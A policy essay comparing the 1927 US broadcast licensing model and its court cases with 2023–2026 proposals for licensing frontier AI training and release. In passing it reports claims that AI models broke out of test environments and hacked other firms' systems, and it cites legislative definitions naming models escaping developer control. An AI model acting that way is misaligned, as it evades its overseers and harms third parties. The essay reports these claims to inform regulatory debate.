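# Revocable licences instead of property rights: whether the US broadcast licensing model suits permits for frontier AI training

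## What the 1927 Radio Act gave broadcasters, and what an AI training permit would be

A US radio or television station holds a broadcast licence rather than owning its frequency. The licence is federal permission to use one frequency for a fixed number of years, on condition that the station serves the public interest. The government may decline to renew the licence when it expires, and may revoke it early for misconduct. Congress adopted this arrangement in the Radio Act of 1927 and kept it in the Communications Act of 1934, which is still in force. The Federal Radio Commission (FRC) administered the first act, and its successor, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), administers the second.

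Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed requiring developers to get government permission before training the most capable AI models. Nobody has settled what legal form that permission would take. One candidate is the broadcast licence, a temporary, conditional privilege that the holder cannot assert as property against the government that granted it. Whether this kind of licence suits AI training depends partly on what Congress did in 1927, which was narrower than the phrase "the public airwaves" suggests.

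### The basic terms

Spectrum is the range of radio frequencies. Two stations in the same area interfere with each other if they transmit on the same frequency or on frequencies too close together. In the 1920s, listeners heard a whistle, two programmes at once, or one station drowning out the other. Receivers of the time needed a gap of 10 kilocycles (now called kilohertz) between stations, and the broadcast band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles, so there were 96 usable channels, six of them reserved for Canada. Interference also travels much farther than a good signal. A 5,000-watt station gave good service for about 100 miles but could spoil reception of a station on a similar wavelength 3,000 miles away. In *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co.* (1929), a federal judge in Chicago found that one extra station on a clear channel would shrink the channel's service area from about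 500,000 square miles to 17,000 or 18,000.

Property and licences differ in what the government owes the holder when it takes them back. If the government seizes land, or regulates it so severely that the owner has effectively lost it, this is called a taking, and the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. When a licence runs out, the holder gets nothing. A broadcaster owns its transmitter, tower and studio but not the permission to switch them on, and without that permission the equipment is worth very little.

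A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A developer produces it in a training run, a very large computation that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

Legislators usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, or compute, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. California's 2025 frontier AI statute, for example, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that figure, while 50,000 such chips running at full speed would need about 23 days.

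A government could require AI developers to get permission before they start or continue a training run (a training permit), or let them train freely but require permission before they offer the finished model to anyone else (a release approval). Broadcasting has had a version of both since 1927. Under section 21 of the Radio Act, anyone who began building a station after the Act took effect needed a construction permit before they could get an operating licence. The permit lapsed automatically if the station was not ready on time.

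The parallel is good on timing but weaker on what the first stage produces. An unlicensed transmitter is useless until its owner turns it on, and then everyone in range can hear it, whereas a developer can run finished weights in private. A government that controlled only release would therefore have no control over how a company used a model internally, which is the main reason to consider licensing the training run itself.

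### How the first licences failed

Congress already had a radio licensing law when broadcasting began. Under the 1912 Act, anyone who operated a transmitter across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor risked a $500 fine and the loss of the apparatus. The licence was "revocable for cause", but legislators had written the law for wireless telegraphy, much of it at sea. The Senate committee behind the bill described voice radio as an experiment with occasional results. The House committee compared the scheme to the documenting of more than 25,000 merchant ships. The Act kept a register of stations but gave the Secretary no power to choose among them.

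Intercity Radio ran a wireless telegraph business from New York under a series of licences, the last of which expired in November 1921. Herbert Hoover, who had become Secretary of Commerce that year, refused to issue a new one because he could find no wavelength on which the company would not interfere with other stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923), the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia held that he had to issue the licence. He could choose only the wavelength, and had to select the one that in his judgment would cause the least interference.

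The Secretary of Commerce then lost most of his remaining power over broadcasters. The Zenith Radio Corporation's licence for a station outside Chicago allowed it to broadcast on 332.4 metres, on Thursday nights between ten and midnight, and only when General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. Zenith broadcast at other hours on a different wavelength, and the government prosecuted. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), Judge Wilkerson of the federal district court in Chicago found for the company. He reasoned that Congress had put the regulations in the statute itself and had withheld from the Secretary any power to add to them. If the statute did let the Secretary divide hours between two rivals, it gave him no standard for doing so, which raised a separate constitutional doubt.

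In July 1926 the Attorney General's office went further and advised that the Secretary could not assign channels, fix hours, limit power or issue licences for a limited period. *Documents of American Broadcasting* (Kahn, 1984) prints that opinion under the heading "Breakdown of the Act of 1912", which is a fair description. The statute still made licences "revocable for cause", but that required the holder to have broken a rule, and by that summer the Secretary had few rules to enforce and no right to turn applicants away.

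New stations went on the air, existing ones scrambled for better channels, and owners began to claim the channels as theirs. The *Chicago Tribune* made one such claim and won. It had broadcast on 302.8 metres since December 1925 to an audience of more than 500,000. In September 1926 a rival group, which included the Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, moved its station to within 50 kilocycles of the *Tribune*'s, and the paper asked the Circuit Court of Cook County to order the rival off. According to Moultry's brief of *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc.*, the *Tribune* argued that it had used the wavelength for a considerable time and spent heavily on the station, and that listeners now associated the wavelength with the paper. The defendants answered that nobody can privately control a wavelength, and that stations 40 kilocycles apart did not interfere with each other anyway.

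The court sided with the *Tribune*, holding that between two broadcasters, the first to use a wavelength had the better right to it. The magazine *Radio Broadcast* called this "a most acceptable precedent", but conceded that it came from "a court of limited jurisdiction". It also reported that a New York station had already hired a former mayor to bring a similar suit over a persistent whistle.

The state trial judge was settling a dispute between two private parties and did not have to decide what a broadcaster could claim against the federal government. Still, the ruling showed that ordinary courts might resolve interference disputes by treating prior use as something close to property. Critics of the government's later scarcity argument have raised that possibility ever since.

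### The waiver and the 1927 Act

Congress closed off that possibility within weeks. A joint resolution of 8 December 1926, preserved in a note to the U.S. Code's title on *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, capped broadcast licences at ninety days and other radio licences at two years. It also required every applicant, before receiving or renewing a licence, to waive in writing any claim against the United States that an earlier licence or earlier use might have created. On its face, the waiver did not affect a claim by one station against another, the kind the *Tribune* had just won.

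The full statute followed on 23 February 1927. Congress asserted US control over all channels in the first section and provided for "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof". The main clauses all survive in amended form in the Communications Act.

| Subject | 1927 section | What Congress provided | Section today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use without ownership | 1 | Private use of channels for limited periods; no right beyond the licence | 301 |
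| Waiver | 5 | No licence until the applicant gives up claims from earlier use | 304 |
| Term | 9 | Three years at most for a broadcast licence, renewable | 307 (now eight years) |
| Public interest standard | 11 | Grant or renewal on a finding of "public interest, convenience, or necessity"; a hearing before refusal | 309 |
| Transfer | 12 | No sale or assignment without the regulator's written consent; limits on foreign owners | 310 |
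| Revocation | 14 | Ending a licence early for false statements, failure to operate as licensed, or breach of the Act or rules | 312 |
| Censorship | 29 | No power of censorship for the regulator; no rule that interferes with free speech | 326 |

The clauses deliberately overlap. Section 11 required each licence to state that it gave no right in the station or the frequency beyond its term, so broadcasters were denied that right in the statute, in the waiver they signed and in the licence itself. The waiver has changed least. Its current version, 47 USC 304, replaces "the ether" with "electromagnetic spectrum" and no longer requires a signature, but applicants still give up the same claim.

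Congress borrowed a phrase from public utility law as the test for who should get a licence, and did not define it. The Interstate Commerce Commission already used similar words when deciding whether a railroad could build a new line. The phrase gave the regulator a standard, though a loose one, which cured the defect Judge Wilkerson had found in the 1912 Act. The FRC could refuse a station, choose its frequency, set its power and hours, and let its licence lapse. Revoking a licence under section 14 was more formal, requiring thirty days' notice and a hearing on request.

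The 1927 Act provided for compensation only when the President closed or took over a station in a war or national emergency. Section 6 required "just compensation to the owners", and section 7 let an unsatisfied owner accept 75 per cent of the offer and sue for the rest. Congress wrote nothing similar for a station whose licence the Federal Radio Commission (FRC) declined to renew. In its first *Annual Report* (1927), the FRC complained that there were far more stations on the air than channels available, and that the law gave it no means of acquiring or condemning any of them. It could therefore reduce their number only by refusing licences.

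Under the 1927 Act, the government had to compensate a broadcaster for taking over its transmitter, but not for withholding its next licence. An AI statute modelled on the Act would presumably make the same distinction. A developer could claim compensation if the government commandeered its data centre or its weights, but officials who refused permission for its next training run would argue that they had taken nothing.

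### What the courts made of it

In March 1928 Congress ordered the Federal Radio Commission (FRC) to divide broadcasting facilities equally among five zones of the country, and that autumn the FRC reshuffled nearly every station. Owners who lost transmitting power, broadcasting hours or their licence went to court, and many argued that the government had taken their property.

General Electric had the best case. It had put about $1.5 million into station WGY in Schenectady, New York, some of it when broadcasting was barely two years old. The FRC renewed WGY's licence on condition that it go silent each night at sunset in Oakland, California, where a sister station used the same frequency. In December that meant signing off at 7:56 p.m. on average, in the middle of evening listening hours. In *General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1929), the D.C. Circuit (then the Court of Appeals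 of the District of Columbia) quoted an earlier ruling that building and running a station before 1927 created no property right against the federal power to regulate, "if that power is properly exercised". The judges added that the licences General Electric had accepted tended to confirm this.

The judges still ruled for General Electric. More than two million people lived within 100 miles of the transmitter, many of whom depended on it for reliable service, and the station had done important experimental work. The judges thought the restriction unreasonable and ordered the FRC to renew the licence with no limit on hours. They did take the company's investment into account, as evidence of what the public would lose.

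The judges could go that far because section 16 allowed them to "alter or revise" the FRC's decisions as seemed just. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the FRC's appeal in 1930 because the lower court had acted as a superior administrative agency and had not given a judicial decision. Congress responded that year by limiting appeals to questions of law and making the FRC's findings of fact conclusive if substantial evidence supported them. By 1938 the court had set aside the regulator's findings once in seven years, and one radio expert called a broadcaster's chance of winning an appeal "infinitesimal".

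New York City did worse than General Electric even before that change. Its municipal station, WNYC, had held successive full-time licences on 570 kilocycles since 1924. In 1928 the FRC made it split the hours equally with a commercial station, WMCA, and the city claimed a property right in the half it had lost. In *City of New York v. Federal Radio Commission* (1929), the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in a paragraph. It reasoned that broadcasting is interstate commerce, that the FRC has to manage all stations as one system, and that both the statute and the city's own licence made its rights subject to that authority. According to WNYC's *City Makes the Case for Public Broadcasting*, the FRC ordered the station off the frequency altogether in 1932.

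Both of those stations stayed on the air, but WMBB-WOK was legally required to stop broadcasting. A Chicago securities firm and a ballroom company shared the station, in the suburb of Homewood, and had spent more than $100,000 on it. In August 1927 the FRC gave them a permit to build a new transmitter. A year later it refused to renew their licence, though nobody had objected to how they ran the station. The FRC needed fewer stations, and it had 196 applications pending in their zone alone. When the owners threatened to carry on without a licence, the government sued to stop them.

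The case went to Judge Wilkerson, who had dismantled the old law in the Zenith case but upheld the new one in his 1929 *American Bond* ruling. He questioned what property the broadcaster was claiming, since a wavelength was intangible, known only by its effects, and produced those effects in receivers that belonged to somebody else. He called the waves "intruders". He also said that the waiver "does not add anything to the regulatory power of the United States", and that Congress had not admitted, by demanding it, that broadcasters had anything to waive.

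Of this record, Wilkerson's reasoning would apply most readily to AI, because he based federal power on the regulation of interstate commerce rather than on public ownership of the ether. As examples of government shutting people out of an established business without compensation, he cited slaughterhouses, harbour pilots, banks and saloons, none of which depended on a publicly owned resource. But he also repeatedly stressed that radio was a limited field in which someone had to be left out, so scarcity played some part in his opinion. The law of takings has also had nearly a century to develop since then.

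On appeal the owners argued that the FRC should have made the surviving stations compensate those that lost out, because the survivors had gained clearer channels from WMBB-WOK's removal. In *American Bond & Mortgage Co. v. United States* (1931), the Seventh Circuit said there "seems much of merit" in this argument but ruled against the owners, partly because they had skipped the appeal that the statute provided. The court also contrasted their case with *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon*, in which the Supreme Court had protected a coal company's mining rights in 1922 against a regulation that went too far. It called the right in coal land "vested" and the right to use the air, which depended on a permit limited in extent and time, "permissive".

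The owners then asked for a rehearing on constitutional grounds, and the Seventh Circuit gave two answers. First, they had applied for a limited licence and enjoyed its benefits, so they could not later assert rights they had surrendered to get it. Second, even if they had surrendered nothing, everyone who invested in broadcasting did so subject to reasonable regulation by Congress. The first answer depends on consent, so the drafters of an AI permit could use it only against developers who had signed up. That is an argument for requiring a waiver early, before permit holders have much to waive. The second answer applies even without consent, provided a court agrees that the regulation is reasonable. The Seventh Circuit agreed because it could see only one way to stop the interference.

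The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question in *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Brothers Bond & Mortgage Co.* (1933). Because Illinois had more than its quota of stations and Indiana had less, the commission gave 560 kilocycles to a station in Gary, Indiana, that served the immigrant communities of the steel district, and deleted the two Chicago stations that had shared the frequency. One of them, WIBO, had cost about $346,000 to build, employed 55 people and had cleared $9,000 in a single month. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that broadcasters "had no right superior to the exercise of this power of regulation" and had invested in the light of it.

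The Chicago stations had also argued that they had broken no rule, and that the FRC could not end their licences without using the revocation procedure. The Court answered that revocation was for misconduct, whereas this was a redistribution among states. It added that the FRC had issued both licences temporarily, expressly subject to the outcome of the Gary application. But Hughes wrote that the FRC could delete stations only in a reasonable way and for a legitimate end, and that the public interest standard did not give it unlimited power.

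In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), a newspaper in Dubuque, Iowa, wanted to open a station, and an existing broadcaster across the river objected that the town could not support both. The Supreme Court held that the FCC did not have to treat the incumbent's loss of business as a reason in itself to refuse the newcomer. In the sentence later lawyers quote most, the Court explained that Congress meant nobody to acquire "anything in the nature of a property right" from a licence. The Court still let the incumbent appeal, because a competitor with money at stake was likely to be the only one motivated enough to point out the FCC's errors.

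No court in these cases ordered compensation for a lost frequency or lost hours, but broadcasters kept a claim to fair treatment. According to an opinion that NAB (1946), the broadcasters' trade association, reprinted for its members, a licensee has no vested right to renewal, but the regulator may not destroy the licensee's investment by refusing renewal unless it decides, in its sound discretion, that the public interest requires so drastic a step. In another opinion, reprinted in NAB (1942), the court accepted that a revocable licence might not be "property" for every constitutional purpose but insisted that the government still could not take it away unfairly or without a hearing. An AI developer whose permit had lapsed could expect at least the same fair treatment, and the government would have to be ready to give its reasons.

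### Public trustee and public trust

Regulators, judges and broadcasters came to describe the licensee as a "public trustee", someone who holds a public resource on the public's behalf and owes duties in return. The D.C. Circuit gave the best-known statement of this idea in 1966, when it wrote in *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* that a broadcaster receives free and exclusive use of a valuable part of the public domain, with enforceable obligations attached. The 1927 Act does not use the phrase "public trustee", but it does contain some of the duties. A station that gave airtime to one candidate for office had to offer the same to the others, and it had to announce who had paid for sponsored material. The FRC could renew a licence only if it found that renewal would serve the public interest.

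A broadcaster's duties as a public trustee are separate from the public trust doctrine, though the two are easy to confuse. The doctrine is a much older common-law rule under which the state holds navigable waters, and the land beneath them, in trust for the people. It limits what the government, as trustee, may give away. The Supreme Court applied it in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), allowing Illinois to take back a stretch of the Chicago lakebed that the legislature had granted to a railway. In broadcasting, the trustee is the private licensee, whose duties limit what it may do with its channel.

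Congress had a chance to write something close to the older doctrine into radio law. Early in 1926 the Senate Interstate Commerce Committee's *Radio control* hearings (1926) took up two bills that would have reaffirmed use of the ether as the "inalienable possession" of the American people and their government. The Act passed a year later omitted those words. In section 1 Congress asserted federal control and denied private ownership, but did not claim title for anyone. Wilkerson saw "no real analogy between this unknown medium and the air or the water".

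The statute therefore supports a modest version of the public trustee idea, in which a broadcaster holds a temporary permission with duties attached. It gives little support to the claim that the government holds the spectrum in trust, as it holds a lakebed. The modest version is probably easier to apply to AI, because a developer trains a model on chips that it owns or rents and electricity that it buys. Unless one counts the public's writings in the training data, there is no obvious public resource to hold in trust. A permit with trustee-like conditions could do without such a resource, but it would need a federal power that covers training and a statute in which Congress spelled out the holder's duties.

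## What the AI permit proposals of 2023 to 2026 would license

Congress has not passed a statute requiring permits for frontier AI. In early December 2026 it was considering three serious frontier AI bills, and the White House was already deciding, without a new statute, when some companies could release their models. A permit could cover starting a training run, continuing one, using the finished model inside the company, or releasing it to other people. Most schemes since 2023 have focused on release. Going by the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, none of the three bills would require a developer to get a permit before training begins. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, since it would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into building them.

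### Early proposals

The best-known early call for a licence came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability, with the power to take the licence away. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

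In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and a way to enforce compliance, and it discussed licences for both developing and deploying frontier models. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a short framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep the licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents.

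Altman and the two senators proposed something quite like a station licence. A company would be licensed to carry on an activity and could lose the licence for behaving badly. Later bills mostly replaced this with checks on individual models.

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, weights and training data on request. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer could train a model and use it in-house without breaching the deployment ban. Taking part in the programme would satisfy the condition for release, whatever the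 tests found. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators asked congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

### Approval before release: the MONITOR Act

All three December 2026 measures would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what happens if the regulator doesn't act.

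Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this "a full-on licensing regime". If the regulator did nothing, the developer could not release the model, just as a station without a licence has not been allowed to broadcast since 1927. The regulator would rely on independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that check a developer's safety measures, rather than do all the testing itself. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies", and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) he argued that legislation should make them compulsory.

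Under MONITOR, approval would attach to a model, so the scheme is less like broadcast licensing than the word "licensing" suggests. The FCC decides every eight years whether a station may keep broadcasting. An AI developer releases a new model every few months, so a regulator that had to approve each one would have far more chances to refuse than the FCC does. But it might have less control over a model already on the market. Hashim and colleagues mention no expiry date for an approval, and without one the developer would never have to justify the model again. The regulator would have to find grounds to withdraw the approval, which is harder than letting it expire.

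A release approval also comes after the developer has paid for the training run, and a refusal would not by itself stop the developer from using the model to write its code or design the next model.

### Licensed auditors: the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has existed in two very different versions. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that circulated in June 2026. Seven weeks later, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the draft's frontier AI provisions as a separate bill with four cosponsors. Trahan's revised version followed late in the year, without Obernolte's name on it.

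The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained such a model or "initiated the training" of one. Under Obernolte and Trahan's text, starting such a run therefore brings a company under the act, but the company does not need permission first.

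What a developer then has to do depends on its size over the previous 36 months:

- A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it is following the plan.
- A "very large" developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A licensed independent verification organisation must also judge whether its plan and safeguards are good enough.

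A developer's safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. This test defines harm more specifically than "public interest, convenience, or necessity" does, but it leaves benefits as open-ended as anything in the Radio Act, and a developer could presumably claim many of them.

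The July bill would create a revocable federal licence for the auditors. An Under Secretary of Commerce would grant it after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if, for example, the auditor had submitted a misleading plan or lost its independence. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the auditor had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. An auditor could also lose its licence without misconduct if new technology had made its methods obsolete, whereas a blameless broadcaster could lose its licence only through non-renewal.

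Under these provisions, the developer made most of the decisions, including whether to deploy a model or use it internally. Its published plan had to explain how it reviewed test results before making those two decisions.

The treatment of state law changed most between July and December. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state AI laws made it harmful on balance (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The July bill would also have overridden state frontier AI laws, but Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues rate the revision the least prescriptive of the three December measures, with no binding federal safety standards. A developer could release a model without federal approval, but the government could still block a dangerous one.

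### Inside the company: the SAFE AI Act

The Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. It is the only one of the three measures with a Republican sponsor, and it reaches furthest into development.

The legislation outlined by Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The sponsors promise civil penalties for violations, due process for companies and, in Jacobs's words, "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Congresswoman Sara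 Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

Testing before internal use covers some of the risks that a release approval misses. When Jacobs announced the outline, her reason was that companies' own models had been breaking out of test environments and hacking other firms' systems. A regulator whose powers began at release would have had no authority over a model in a test environment. However, the blocking power that Hashim and colleagues describe still applies to release. For internal use, they report testing and standards but do not say that a company must wait for approval.

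More unusually, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, could require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people.

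A limit on inputs could control training runs without requiring permits. Suppose CAISI limited each developer's next training run to twice the computation used for its previous model. A run ten times the size of the previous one would be illegal, but a run within the limit could start without approval. The closest equivalent in broadcasting is the cap on a station's transmitting power, which the FRC wrote into each licence. The FRC could enforce this cap easily because a station had no right to broadcast except on its licence's terms. CAISI would be limiting an activity that remained lawful by default, and it would first have to know that a run was planned or under way.

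The Secretary of Commerce would also get emergency powers to halt dangerous models. Jacobs describes these powers as "targeted" and reserves them for serious and immediate danger. Halting a model still in training would serve the same purpose as revoking a licence, since it would stop something the developer had already begun, but the developer would not need to hold a licence for the order to apply.

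These emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in early 2027, the evaluators and standards would arrive in the second half of 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing. By contrast, the 1927 Congress ended broadcasters' existing licences within 60 days, and the FRC put stations on temporary permits while it decided what to do with them.

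A related proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

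### The approvals already happening

Meanwhile, the executive branch has acquired a good deal of control over AI model releases. This began in April 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, officials were to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models scored highly enough to count as "covered frontier models".

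Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they gave it to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners with officials. The order also disclaimed any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available sibling. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. In practice, the public as a whole lost access to both models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 26 June OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. It said the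 government had requested the limited launch. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working towards general availability. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished in mid-October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues reported that by December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

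The administration describes all this as cooperation. The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), emphasises innovation, cyber defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. In the order, Trump promised to work "collaboratively with the private sector" and criticised burdensome regulation. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly described the order as stopping short of formal licensing, and raised the concern that developers might decline to take part, leaving gaps in coverage. But it also suggested that Congress consider the order alongside the administration's decision to make Anthropic suspend access to a model.

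Critics on both the left and the right call the result de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) presents this as a prediction made when Trump signed the order and confirmed by the end of June. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argued that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner is inferring the developers' motives, and OpenAI gave a different reason for its limited launch, which it presented as the best way to work with the administration towards wider access. OpenAI also objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)).

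Whatever the motive, the critics are right about the effect in OpenAI's case. OpenAI held back a product at the government's request and launched it broadly only after the government agreed, so it had in substance obtained a release approval, which took twelve days. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as a way to put this existing practice into law.

The practice lacks almost everything that let broadcasters contest the FRC's decisions. There is no public test for release, no required finding and no hearing, and the executive order includes the usual clause denying that it gives anyone enforceable rights against the government. Export controls rest on a statute, but Congress wrote it mainly to govern what leaves the country. Before the controls on Anthropic, the order's disclaimer may have reflected the fact that a permit system needs a statute, whether existing or new. According to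 Just Security, courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose a permit system without one.

Herbert Hoover was in a comparable position until 1927, when Congress supplied the missing powers and a standard for using them. Conner wants something similar for AI, with a temporary power to restrict models, public disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. He concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes giving CAISI the lead in evaluations that the order assigned to intelligence and cyber-defence agencies. RANE, a risk analysis firm, doubts the whole direction and warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American companies and shift sales to Chinese rivals.

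None of this regulates training. The order gives developers a voluntary way to find out whether a model "under development" will count as covered. Officials learned of Mythos's abilities after Anthropic had already trained it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The company had been subject to the June controls, and its draft would make it hard for the government to repeat them.

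The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An Anthropic spokesperson called these "sensible policies" and said the company had advocated them since June (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)).

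The figures are conventional, and the July FRONTIER Act has the same ones. The draft is narrow because of the word "imminent" and because Commerce would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case against the model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell judges to weigh the harm from not blocking the model.

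Broadcast law puts the burden on the applicant. General Electric won back its evening broadcasting hours when judges could still rewrite the Federal Radio Commission's decisions, but even it had to apply for a licence first. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer would not need permission, and the government would have to win a lawsuit before it could stop a release.

The evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce would have no power to set standards for them or to define a safe model. The draft would override state frontier AI laws and bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thought the draft could make dangerous models harder to stop, though he credited its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough",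 and the company promised changes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

One can read the draft as self-protection, as Hashim does. It is also the predictable response of a company whose products the government had withdrawn using a power meant for exports. Making a blocking power harder for officials to abuse also makes it harder for them to use quickly, and Anthropic chose to accept that tradeoff.

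### State laws, and the schemes side by side

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, all of which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Developers don't need the state's approval to start a training run or release a model. These laws still matter to the federal debate because drafters in Washington borrowed from them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June federal draft, unlike the California and New York laws, did not tie catastrophic risk to a single incident. By July, the FRONTIER Act included the single-incident wording. Ziosi (2026) argued in *Trust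 but Verify* that how California carries out its law could also matter well beyond the state.

In the table, a dash marks a point that neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor the sponsors' announcements cover.

| Scheme | What needs permission | Test | Term | How the government can refuse or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast licence | Building a station, then operating it | Public interest, convenience and necessity | Up to eight years, renewable | Refuse renewal, or revoke for cause; the station can seek a hearing and appeal |
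| S. 2938 (2025) | Release | Taking part in federal testing | No expiry for a model | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
| MONITOR Act | Release | — | — | Withhold approval |
| SAFE AI Act | No permit to train; testing before internal use and release | Government safety standards | — | Block release, limit growth or inputs, order an emergency halt, impose civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Nothing by default | Outside evaluation; no binding federal standards | — | Block a dangerous model |
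| White House arrangement | Release, in practice | Unpublished | None; up to 30 days' early access | Ask the company to wait, or apply export controls |
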